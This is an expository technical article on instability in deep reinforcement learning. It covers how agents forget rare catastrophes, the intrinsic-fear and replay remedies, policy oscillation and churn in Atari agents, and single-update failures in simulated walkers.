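At the start of the Pong experiment, the agent attempted a catastrophic action in about one of every 166 observations. The penalties made these attempts rarer, and after about 200,000 frames they occurred around once in 100,000 observations. The agent updated its network every 20 steps, so about 5,000 updates then passed between penalties. Those updates improved its play elsewhere in the game, but they also changed parameters that the network uses near the bottom of the screen. Without new data from that area to correct them, the resulting errors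 could build up until the catastrophic action became likely again. The agent then tried the action, received the penalty and relearned to avoid it. Failures then disappeared from the data, and the errors could start to build up again.

This could not happen to an agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table, because updating one state's value would not change the others. But a table is impractical for a game with as many possible screens as Pong.

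A replay buffer delays the loss. Suppose a buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the algorithm draws a batch of 32 stored steps after every fourth step of play. While one step in 166 is a catastrophe, the buffer holds about 600 of them, and roughly 18% of batches include at least one. Then the agent learns to avoid the zone. New steps overwrite the old ones, and the last catastrophe disappears from the buffer 100 episodes after it happened. Once it is the only one left, just 0.03% of batches include it. During those 100 episodes the algorithm makes 25,000 updates, so it draws the last catastrophe

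25,000 × 32 / 100,000 = 8 times on average.

A buffer ten times as large would keep the catastrophe for 1,000 episodes, but the algorithm would still sample it only eight times on average, at longer intervals. A larger buffer therefore delays forgetting but doesn't increase the number of times the network trains on each failure.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that learned perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then switched to diagonal parking. PPO, which has no replay buffer, soon lost much of its skill at perpendicular parking. Soft actor-critic kept the skill as long as its buffer held enough of the old samples, and forgot it as new data replaced them. This supports the buffer's role in forgetting, but because the researchers changed the task deliberately, it does not show that success at a single task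 pushes old data out of the buffer in the same way.

Two older studies found forgetting within one task. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020), agents learned a long chain of sub-tasks from demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning. They reached the early sub-tasks far more often than the later ones, so most updates concerned the early ones. The agents improved at these but got worse at the later sub-tasks, which carried much larger rewards. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that learning in one part of a game can interfere with what the network has learned in another, and concluded that the usual definition of a task may be misleading.

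### A learned danger model

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues described the same loop in DQN agents in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018). They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate it. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more reward, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the episode ends.

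A good policy moves right when the agent is below some threshold on the hill and left when it is above it. The DQN agent soon learned to avoid falling, but with further training its policy collapsed to moving right everywhere. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. In the part of the hill that an agent still visits once it avoids falling, reward always increases with height. Once the replay buffer contains no falls, the network can extrapolate that trend and predict high reward at the edge.

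Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts danger. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer. It stores earlier states, from further back in the episode, in a safe buffer. The second network trains on batches drawn half from each buffer and learns to predict the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. The DQN agent then learns from a lower target:

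new target = usual target − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.5 and the danger network gives the next state a probability of 0.8, the target falls by 0.4. The danger buffer keeps its examples after the main replay buffer has lost them, so the penalty can continue even if the agent hasn't failed for a long time.

With λ at 40 and k at 5, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. On the cart-pole task with a small k, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, the predicted danger rose only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore set k to 20.

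They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, labelling every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, it raised the reward and reduced the number of lost lives. In Seaquest, it raised the reward but barely changed the rate of lost lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN agent scored nothing in the available time, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. We can learn little about forgetting from Freeway, because the plain agent never learned to cross and so had no skill to lose. The extra penalty probably helped there by giving the agent feedback more often than the game does.

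### When the penalty changes the best policy

Intrinsic fear penalises every state that resembles the run-up to a catastrophe, including states that the best policy needs to pass through. Lipton and colleagues raise this concern themselves and prove a limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

average reward with the penalty ≥ best possible average reward − λε.

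This holds because the original best policy is still available after the change, and the penalty lowers its score by at most λε. The best policy under the new rules must score at least as high, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score.

With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the limit is useless once the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in the danger zone, because 40 × 0.025 is 1, which is the entire range of the reward. This could happen in a game that gives more reward the closer the player gets to the edge. The result also assumes that the danger network is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy for the altered reward. A second theorem covers errors in the danger network, which matter less as it trains on more data.

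Later work shows that the effect of such penalties can depend strongly on their settings. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a learned fear signal to navigate a simulated pavement. When they changed the threshold that activated the signal, the agent showed a range of avoidance behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

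In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to states that resemble remembered unsafe ones, and adjust its size according to the critic's estimated error. On simulated navigation and running tasks, with six seeds per method, their agents broke the safety limits much less often than most competing agents and earned similar returns. When they replaced the memory-based penalty with a constant, returns fell. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger penalty does not reliably make an agent safer.

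Gao and colleagues also offer a different explanation for repeated violations, which is that the policy favours actions whose safety costs the critic underestimates. This can happen even when unsafe examples are plentiful, and the same selection effect can distort a cooling controller's estimates of energy use. Their method's memory holds unsafe states from the previous policy rather than a permanent record of early failures, so the experiments do not test whether the method prevents long-term forgetting.

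Another approach is to calculate the penalty. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives one large enough that any path leading to a violation within a fixed horizon has a lower return than a safe path. However, the Pong agent returned to the zone even though its penalty was already large enough to make every visit a bad choice. The calculation determines which policy is best, but it can't ensure that a network continues to represent that policy once its data no longer contains the failures.

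Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use separate buffers to train a simulated four-legged robot. Their safety critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright over the next steps, and every training batch contains a fixed share of past failures. They give the same reason as Lipton and colleagues, that falls become rare as the policy improves and the critic could forget them. When they added noise and external pushes, their robot succeeded more often than one trained with plain PPO. But the experiments compare complete methods and prediction horizons and include no version with a single mixed buffer, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from remembering failures.

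### Replaying crashes

A simpler remedy is to train more often on catastrophic states stored in memory. Lipton and colleagues tried this and found no improvement over plain DQN. They suspect that the agent needs to learn about the whole danger zone. Replaying a failure corrects the value of the final step, but at that step the agent may have no safe action left.

Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, found a similar result with a simulated car. The car earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 1 for hitting the boundary or another, randomly moving car. An agent trained with PPO still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps, and they thought the crashes were related to forgetting.

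Ferguson and Law saved the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward, and began some later episodes from one of those states. They did this because PPO learns from fresh data, so they couldn't store old crashes and train on them again. The change visibly altered the critic's value estimates and made the agent drive more cautiously, but it did not improve the average reward.

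There are several possible reasons. The same starting state may not lead to the same crash, because the other car moves at random. A cautious driver may also avoid some crashes but reach the target less often, and an average reward combines the two effects. Some crashes may have come from noise rather than forgetting. The simulator added noise to the car's observed position with a standard deviation of a tenth of the area's width, enough to make a crash hard to avoid at times. Ferguson and Law did not repeat the Pong test with learning switched off. They call their version of replay naive and suggest that a better one might work.

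Recent navigation studies restart the robot much closer to the crash. In *SEA-Nav* (2026), a four-legged robot often restarts from a state about two seconds before a collision, so it can try again without repeating the whole route. The method does this more often as the robot gets better at reaching its goals, when collisions would otherwise become rare in the data.

*ESCAPE* (2026) compared restart points for a navigation policy. On hard courses, the robot succeeded 67.9% of the time when every episode restarted from the beginning and 72.9% when it went back 15 steps. Going back 20 steps helped it reach more goals on these courses but made it too cautious, which lowered its overall success. A mixture of 15 steps, 20 steps and full restarts worked best. These gains show that practice near a collision is useful, but the robot may just be learning to recover from situations it had never mastered.

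Too many similar failures in the data can also slow learning. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) let a robot continue after a collision instead of ending the episode. With a high limit on collisions per episode, the replay buffer filled with nearly identical failures, and the success rate stayed below that of agents whose episodes ended at the first collision. A filter that discarded collisions in almost the same pose kept collisions below 1% of the stored data, even with up to 50 allowed per episode.

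### The same data in a different order

The Pong test could not separate the effect of the changing data from the other effects of learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) did so in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, for language models that solve logic, mathematics and programming problems. The model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none scores above the average and the question has no effect on the update. A question that the model has mastered therefore drops out of training, much as the forbidden zone did in Pong.

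Shen and colleagues saved the above-average answers from a reinforcement learning run, then trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate them, one with the answers in their original order and the other with them in random order. The data and settings were otherwise identical, so any difference between the copies came from the order. To measure forgetting, they took the best success rate the model had reached on each question so far, subtracted its current rate, and averaged the result over all questions.

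The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. The largest gap was on programming problems with a small Llama model, which ended 12.4 percentage points below its earlier bests with the original order and 4.3 points below with the random one. The original order also produced higher peaks, which outweighed the extra forgetting in two of the six cases. So the changing data can cause forgetting without any reinforcement learning updates, though the net effect on final performance varies.

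Replay worked better here than for the simulated car. During reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues added a small term that trains the model on its own past correct answers, with more weight on questions that are currently hard for it. Forgetting fell in seven of eight settings. For the largest model, with eight billion parameters, it dropped from 17.5 to 4.5 points on mathematics, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. The method replays past successes, so the result may not carry over to replaying past failures.

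The one exception was a set of number puzzles on which the model without replay stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8% accuracy, against 58.6% with replay. It showed little forgetting by this measure because it had learned so little. As it forgot how to solve certain puzzles, it stopped producing correct answers to them, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. The Pong agent could relearn a forgotten danger because it ran into the penalty again, but a model that no longer finds a correct answer to a puzzle may never relearn how to solve it.

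## Atari players: preferred actions that change with almost every update

The greedy policy of an agent like DQN can keep changing long after its average score has levelled off. In *policy oscillation*, which researchers have known about since 1996, the agent cycles among a few policies forever because each policy produces data that makes a different one look better. This occurs even in problems small enough to work through by hand. In *policy churn*, which researchers identified in 2022 in agents that play Atari games, almost every update changes the preferred action in many states, and most of the changes are unrelated to improvement.

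### A two-state problem with no stable policy

Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with two states. In state 2, the agent can only go back to state 1. In state 1, policy A always moves to state 2 and earns nothing. Policy B tries to stay in state 1. With probability p it succeeds and earns a reward, and otherwise it moves to state 2. If the reward is 1 and both p and the discount factor are 0.9, policy B has a discounted return of about 8.3 from state 1 and 7.4 from state 2, while policy A has a return of zero from both.

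An agent that stored the two values in a table would soon find policy B. The agent in the example has only one parameter, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and state 2 as 2w. It alternates between fitting w to data from its current policy and switching to whichever policy looks best under the fitted values.

Suppose the agent starts with policy A. All returns are zero, so the best fit is w = 0. Trying to stay then looks worth 0.9, the expected immediate reward, and moving looks worth 0, so the agent switches to policy B.

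Under policy B it spends ten of every eleven steps in state 1. The w that best fits the returns of 8.3 and 7.4, weighted by these visits, is about 7. The agent therefore values state 1 at 7 and state 2 at 14, and compares

staying: 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 14) ≈ 7.8

moving: 0.9 × 14 = 12.6.

The agent switches back to policy A, and the cycle starts again. More data would not help, because each fit is already the best possible. Bertsekas analyses a method that, like DQN, computes its targets from the agent's own estimates. With these numbers, that method gives a w of about 3.9 instead of 7, which leads to the same cycle.

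Most algorithms change w in small steps instead of refitting it completely. When w is below 1.11, staying looks better, so the agent follows policy B, whose data push w up. When w is above 1.11, moving looks better, so the agent follows policy A, whose data pull w down. As a result, w settles near 1.11 while the policy keeps switching. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this *chattering*. Someone who watched only w would conclude that training had finished, even though the current policy's return was still jumping between 0 and 8.3.

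Geoffrey Gordon described chattering in a 1996 technical report. He studied SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that computes its targets from the action the agent actually takes next. Bertsekas presented policy oscillation at a workshop in April 1996 and discussed it in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, a book he wrote with John Tsitsiklis. Gordon later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that SARSA's parameters must end up in a bounded region. The proof gives little information about how good the policies in that region are.

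Oscillation arises because the agent fits its values mostly to the states it visits, but chooses its next policy partly from values in states it rarely visits. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) shows this in a row of four states. The first policy always moves right, spending 89% of its time in the last state and about 1% in the first two. The fitted values in those two states are so poor that the next policy always moves left, and the one after that always moves right again. When the fit gives every state equal weight, the method finds the best policy in two rounds. A learning agent can't easily do this, because its data comes mostly from the states its policy leads to.

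Bertsekas argues that oscillation also seriously hurts performance on larger problems, and uses Tetris as evidence. With 22 hand-designed features of the board, methods of this kind averaged a few thousand points. A random search over the weights of the same features averaged between 600,000 and 900,000, so the features were good enough for far better play. Oscillation may not fully explain the low scores, because two other approaches, one of them a policy-gradient method, also averaged only a few thousand points with these features.

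### Settling on the worst policy

An agent can stop oscillating and still have a bad policy. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) built a problem in which the agent settles on the worst available policy every time. From the start, the left route passes through state B and then D, earning 0 in total, while the right route passes through C and then E, earning 2. The remaining reward is 0 at B, −1 at D, 2 at C and 3 at E. The value function has to give B and E the same value, and likewise C and D.

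While the agent goes right, it correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. This also gives B a value of 3, so left looks better. While the agent goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. This also gives C a value of −1, so left still looks better. The agent ends up going left wherever it starts, although the value function could represent the value of every state on the right route without error.

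Young and Sutton ran Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, and two actor-critic methods 30 times each on this problem. All of them settled on the left route. Q-learning first moved towards the better route, but its return suddenly dropped as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting. In a similar problem designed to cause oscillation, Q-learning kept switching routes, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two. A policy that changes gradually can avoid oscillation but still settle on a worse policy. Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (2011) also connects the two kinds of method, explaining oscillation by treating greedy methods as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods.

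Larger networks help. In a version of these problems for DQN, agents with four hidden units learned the better route, while 23 of 30 runs with two hidden units settled on the worse route and the other seven oscillated. But an agent can still miss the best policy even when its value function can represent that policy's values exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, tested a variant of DQN with such a value function on a problem with two states and two actions. Three runs started from the same parameters, close to the best policy. One converged to it, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies. Each policy's data pulled the parameters towards a different point, and chance determined which of these points a run reached.

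### Measuring churn on Atari games

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes in ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their measure of policy change is

W = states whose greedy action switches / all states compared.

The experiments compared the network before and after a single update, on states drawn from the replay buffer. They covered 15 Atari games, with three seeds per game, and two agents, Double DQN and R2D2. Double DQN is a version of DQN that picks the best next action with one copy of the network and estimates that action's value with another, which limits overestimation. R2D2 has a network with a memory of earlier screens, plays 192 games in parallel and learns from 2,560 stored steps per update, compared with 32 for Double DQN.

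On average, one update changed the preferred (greedy) action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. Each Double DQN update used only 32 steps from a buffer of a million. At a rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten million updates would change its preferred action in each state a million times on average. By comparison, a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times during its whole training.

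Churn was usually highest early in training, but even when performance was flat, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. This was also true in Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal.

Many practitioners expected the policy to change far more slowly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. Answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000, while the measured value was about 1.

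Some changes are quickly reversed. In Skiing, the policy differed from its starting point almost as much after one update as after 100, so the preferred action in many states must have switched back and forth. In Gravitar, the differences built up more over successive updates.

### Narrowing down the cause

Most of the churn does not seem to come from switches between joystick actions that do the same thing. R2D2 does have such redundant actions. In Pong, for example, it chooses among all 18 Atari actions, although only up, down and standing still matter. Schaul and colleagues tested whether redundancy caused the churn by giving the agent three copies of every action, 54 in total, and found that most switches were not between copies of the same action. Churn was also similar across games with very different numbers of useful actions.

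Another possible cause of the churn is a feedback loop in which a changed policy produces different data, which then change the policy again. To break this loop, the researchers trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames, then used a frozen copy of the policy to generate all further data. The churn stayed high, so shifting data is not its main cause.

The targets still changed in that test, because Double DQN computes them from its own estimates. The researchers next replaced them with the returns that the frozen policy earned. This turned the task into supervised learning with noisy labels, and churn stayed at a similar level. Churn therefore doesn't depend on the agent learning from its own estimates.

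Churn fell dramatically only when all of the network except a linear part was frozen, and it rose with the number of layers trained. In a deep network, an update for one state can change the estimates for every other state. A linear part on top of frozen features still shares parameters between states, but it can't change the features.

Small gaps between action values also contribute, because a slight shift in one estimate can then reverse their order. The researchers tried Advantage Learning, a method that artificially lowers the values of actions other than the best one. The gaps grew and churn decreased substantially.

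Schaul and colleagues conclude from these tests that churn requires both a deep network and noisy updates, which can result from small batches, high learning rates or unreliable targets. Their digit classifier had a deep network but showed no large churn, which fits this view. In Catch, a small game about catching a falling ball with a paddle, gradually cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its original value also reduced churn after the agent had mastered the game.

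The researchers doubt that policy oscillation explains much of the churn. Oscillation in the two-state problem comes from a value function that is too limited, whereas their networks should approximate the values of any policy quite well. If limited capacity were the cause, bigger networks should also churn less, but deeper ones churned more. In Catch, wider layers increased churn in a DQN-like agent but reduced it in a simpler one. The test with fixed data and actual returns is stronger evidence, because the agent only evaluated one frozen policy and so could not oscillate, yet the churn continued.

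### Why the score often stays the same

An agent can change its preferred actions constantly and still play well if the choice rarely matters. In Catch, the paddle can move either way while the ball is high, as long as it reaches the ball in time. After the agent had mastered the game, most changes occurred in states where several actions were equally good. Changes became rarer and rarer in states where the move decided whether the paddle caught the ball.

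Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value in every state a *null space*. Atari games tend to have large null spaces. Moving left and then up often leads to the same place as moving up and then left, and some actions have no effect while a character is falling.

But even a small share of harmful switches can make the score fluctuate. Suppose an update changes the greedy action in 5% of states, one switch in a hundred matters, and an episode has 1,000 decisions. If the switches are independent, the chance that the episode contains at least one that matters is

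1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.01)^1000 ≈ 39%.

One such action can lose a life in a game or make a steady simulated walker fall. This could explain some of the fluctuation in the DQN agent's scores. That agent replayed the same 100 openings at every evaluation, so only changes in the network could alter its score.

The flat scores that Schaul and colleagues report do not rule this out, because they smoothed the curves over 10 million frames. Double DQN makes 625,000 updates in that time, so a drop lasting a few thousand updates would hardly be visible. They also did not measure how much of the fluctuation in the score comes from churn.

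Churn seems to be more dangerous when the agent can't test its new preferences. In normal training, if an update makes a bad action look best, the agent tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from fixed data can't correct itself this way. Earlier work by one of the researchers found that even a copy of a good policy can become unstable or collapse when it keeps training on data collected by the frozen original. Schaul and colleagues suggest churn is part of the reason. Churn could have contributed to the Pong agent's return to the forbidden zone for the same reason. However, that agent used an actor-critic method, and they have only preliminary evidence of high churn in such methods.

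Low churn isn't necessarily a good sign either. In Freeway, one of three Double DQN runs learned to play well. The other two collapsed to a score of zero and had much less churn than the successful run.

### Churn as exploration

Schaul and colleagues argue that churn may even be useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many different actions. Their Double DQN agents usually act at random in 1% of steps. To test the idea, the researchers cut this to zero after the first 2% of training, and the agents still learned well in many games.

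They then reduced the effect of churn on behaviour by having the agent choose its actions with an older copy of the network, replaced only every 7,500 updates. The agent still learned in the usual way. This change lowered the score in some games even though the agent still took random actions. When they also removed the random actions, performance collapsed in most games. Churn can apparently replace random exploration in these games, though each variant was run with only three seeds.

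Exploration through churn has some advantages over random actions. The next greedy move often cancels a random one, but an agent whose preference has changed can keep acting on it until a later update changes it again. Churn also tends to favour actions that look nearly as good as the best one. This is safer in games where a random move can be deadly, but it may help less when the agent is stuck and needs to try something that looks bad.

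These benefits require far less churn than DQN produces. When the researchers replaced the acting copy about every 1,000 updates, the agent kept most of the benefit, although performance improved further in some games with more frequent replacement. Agents trained with Advantage Learning churn less, and they also learned without random actions.

### How churn can feed on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, argue that churn harms learning. They use the word more broadly, for any change in a network's output on inputs that were not in the training batch. For a small update, the change in the estimated value of an untrained state and action is approximately

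step size × overlap × error on the trained example.

The overlap measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters. It is the product of their gradients, which give the direction in parameter space that raises each estimate. In a table, the overlap between different entries is zero, so there is no churn, but in a deep network the overlap is rarely zero.

In actor-critic methods, churn in one network can cause errors in the other. If an update to the critic accidentally changes its estimates in a state outside the batch, the actor, which follows those estimates, may move towards a worse action there. The critic uses the actor's choices to compute its next targets, so the actor's error affects the critic's next update. Tang and Berseth call this the *chain effect* of churn. They derive each link mathematically and argue that the errors can accumulate and amplify one another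 over many updates.

PPO has a related problem because its clipping rule applies only to states in the current batch. The rule typically takes effect once an action's probability has changed by 20%, but an update can change the policy much more in other states, including states from earlier batches where the policy had stayed within the limit.

### A penalty on unintended changes

Tang and Berseth's remedy, *CHAIN* (short for Churn Approximated Reduction), adds a penalty to the usual training objective. At every update, the algorithm draws a second batch of states from the stored data, separate from the training batch, and compares the current network with its version from one update earlier. For a value network, it minimises

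usual loss + λ × average of (current value − previous value)²,

where the average is over the second batch. For a policy network, the penalty measures how much the policy's actions or their probabilities have changed. Ideally the algorithm would penalise the change that the coming update is about to cause. It can't know that change in advance, so it pushes back against the previous one.

The penalty's strength, λ, depends on the scale of the rewards. In one version, the algorithm adjusts λ so that the penalty stays at a fixed fraction of the usual loss. If the usual loss averages 2, the squared change averages 0.001 and the target fraction is 5%, then λ is 0.05 × 2 / 0.001 = 100.

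Tang and Berseth first tested CHAIN with Double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using six seeds. CHAIN reduced churn and raised the score, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. It also improved PPO's return in most simulated robot tasks. For TD3 and soft actor-critic, penalizing changes in the policy often helped, but penalizing changes in the critic made little difference, and they suspect this is because the slowly updated copies of the critic already limit its churn.

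The penalty also helped agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. On a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, an actor-critic method called AWAC scored 81.1 with a standard error of 13.5. With a penalty on policy churn, it scored 99.7 with a standard error of 2.0 over twelve seeds. The smaller standard error suggests that the runs became more consistent, but the baseline score comes from a public benchmark, so the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. With a different method, the policy penalty improved the score on five of six maze tasks and lowered it on the other.

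The largest gains came with bigger networks, which often make PPO perform worse unless the learning rate is lowered. Tang and Berseth trained PPO for 10 million steps on three simulated robots, with six seeds each and lower learning rates for the larger networks:

| Network | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size, PPO | 2,238 | 1,620 | 3,317 |
| 4 times wider, PPO | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
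| 4 times wider, PPO with CHAIN | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |
| 4 times deeper, PPO | 2,778 | 3,489 | 2,846 |
| 4 times deeper, PPO with CHAIN | 3,760 | 4,091 | 3,243 |

The standard errors range from 109 to 269. The gains with wider networks on Ant and Humanoid are much larger than these errors, but the gain with a deeper network on Walker2d could be due to chance. Larger networks also had more policy churn, which supports the idea that churn is one reason they are hard to train. CHAIN only partly solves the problem, since the return still grows more slowly than network size.

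These experiments show that a penalty on churn can raise the average return. They are weaker evidence about instability within a run, because the curves and tables give averages over seeds, not the number of times a run lost a good policy. An agent with CHAIN could reach higher returns and still have sudden drops.

The results are compatible with those of Schaul and colleagues. CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and the Double DQN agents on MinAtar kept their usual random actions, so they did not depend on churn for exploration. Schaul and colleagues would prefer a separate exploration mechanism that engineers could adjust without disturbing learning. It is not yet known how much churn an agent can lose before it explores too little, and the amount probably differs between games.

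Another approach makes the agent's behaviour steadier without trying to reduce the value network's churn. Kapturowski and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding a second network output that learns to imitate the agent's usual mixture of greedy and random actions.

Tang and Berseth also expect less churn to slow the *loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to learn new targets during training. When the estimates for different states overlap heavily, the network has fewer independent ways to change them, and other researchers have found that this goes along with lost plasticity. Penalizing churn pushes the overlap towards zero. Tang, Berseth and three co-authors explored this idea in a 2025 paper on agents that must keep learning as their tasks change.

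## Simulated walkers: one update between a steady gait and a fall

In Atari games, churn often does little harm because many moves lead to the same result. A simulated walker has less room for error, because each joint command starts from the posture the previous one left, and one bad step can end the episode. On the two-legged Walker2d, PPO's current policy often performed well below the best policy from the same run, and measurement noise explained little of the gap. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a single update can change the return of such a policy.

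The researchers study the *return landscape*, the mapping from a policy's parameters to the return it earns. If the parameters are a position on a map, the return is the height of the ground there, although the real map has tens of thousands of dimensions. Each update moves the policy a short distance. The researchers used a deterministic simulator, removed exploration noise and started every episode from the same state, so that the same parameters would always give the same return.

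### The return after one more update

The direction of an update depends partly on chance. TD3 and soft actor-critic draw a random batch of 256 stored steps, and PPO collects a new batch with a randomly perturbed policy, so the same saved policy can lead to many different new ones. Rahn and colleagues made many separate updates from the same saved policy and recorded the return of each resulting policy, which gives the *post-update return distribution*. They say a policy with a wide distribution is in a *noisy neighbourhood*.

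They summarise the bad outcomes with the *left-tail probability*, the share of updates after which the return is less than half its most common value. They find that value by sorting the returns into 100 bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one.

For example, suppose 20 separate updates lead to 17 returns of about 3,000 and one each of 1,800, 1,200 and 400. The most common return is 3,000, so the threshold is 1,500. Two of the 20 returns are below it, so the left-tail probability is 10%. The mean is 2,720. A second policy whose updates all led to returns of 2,720 would have the same mean but a left-tail probability of zero.

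### Six hundred policies

Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, soft actor-critic and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved ten policies from every run, for a total of 600. They applied 1,000 separate updates to each policy and tested each updated policy for 1,000 time steps. Their main tasks used four robots in the Brax physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged ant.

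Policies with the same average return differed widely in how much their returns varied after one update. Some policies' returns hardly changed, while others lost more than half of their usual return in as many as roughly 10% of updates. All three algorithms produced both kinds of policy.

Differences in gait can explain this. In one comparison, two hopper policies from soft actor-critic had similar returns but moved differently. One had a curved posture that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its returns after updates had a long left tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and its returns after updates stayed close together. An algorithm that compares only average returns would not favor the upright gait.

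Left-tail probabilities were also substantial when the ant and the walker started from states the agent had visited during training, so the failures do not depend on the chosen starting state. In a smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games, one update usually changed the return a lot relative to its mean. But the distributions had different shapes there, and the left-tail probability described them less well.

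A noisy neighbourhood can make a learning curve jagged even when the agent forgets nothing. If a curve has 200 points and each evaluated policy has a 5% chance of being one of the bad successors, about ten points will show the return cut by more than half. Most of these drops should be short, because the parameters have barely moved and most further updates lead to a good policy again. The noise therefore doesn't explain a collapse that lasts for thousands of updates.

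### The same gait until one misstep

A policy might lose half its return because it walks worse throughout the episode, or because it walks normally and then falls. To distinguish these cases, Rahn and colleagues compared ten pairs of policies per robot. Both policies in a pair were one update away from the same TD3 policy, but one succeeded, with a return within 10% of the mean, and the other failed, with a return below half the most common value.

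For each pair, they plotted the failing policy's cumulative reward against the successful policy's at the same moment. The points lie on a diagonal if both earn reward at the same rate, so a policy that walks worse throughout would leave the diagonal from the start. Nearly all the pairs began on the diagonal, and the line went flat when the failing policy suddenly stopped earning reward.

In the walker task, the flat part begins when the robot falls, which ends the episode. If a walker earns 3 points per step and falls at step 300 of 1,000, its return is 900 instead of 3,000, even though its first 299 steps were fine. In HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end early, the failing policies got stuck in a position that earned little, but some later recovered and earned reward at the old rate. The update had evidently pushed a policy that was already close to failure into a mistake, without erasing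 its gait.

### How a feedback loop magnifies a small change

A small change in the parameters affects every action, and the effects can add up because each action changes the state in which the agent chooses the next one. In a simple model, an update makes the robot lean 0.01 degrees further at each step, and the robot's own dynamics multiply any existing extra lean by a factor *a*:

extra lean at the next step = *a* × current extra lean + 0.01°.

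The update is the same size in both columns below. The gaits differ only in whether they amplify or correct an existing lean.

| Step | Extra lean, *a* = 1.1 | Extra lean, *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16° | 0.07° |
| 25 | 0.98° | 0.09° |
| 50 | 11.6° | 0.10° |
| 60 | 30.3° | 0.10° |

With a = 0.9, the extra lean never exceeds 0.1 degrees, but with a = 1.1, the robot has probably fallen by step 60. A real walker is more complicated because its feet hit the ground and its joints have limits, but trained policies also show this kind of growth.

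Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the initial torso angle of a simulated walker by 0.0005 degrees. The simulator and the trained soft actor-critic policy were both deterministic. After about 50 steps, the walker's movements had clearly diverged from the original run, and the total reward varied considerably.

They measured this sensitivity with the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, λ, the average rate at which a tiny deviation grows. After t steps the deviation has been multiplied by about e^(λt), so it grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. In the lean example, λ is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 for the unstable gait and ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for the stable one. With TD3 and soft actor-critic, λ was negative on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the walker and cheetah tasks it was positive for both algorithms, and also for Dreamer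 V3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. When a controller did nothing, λ was zero on every task, so the trained policies had introduced the sensitivity.

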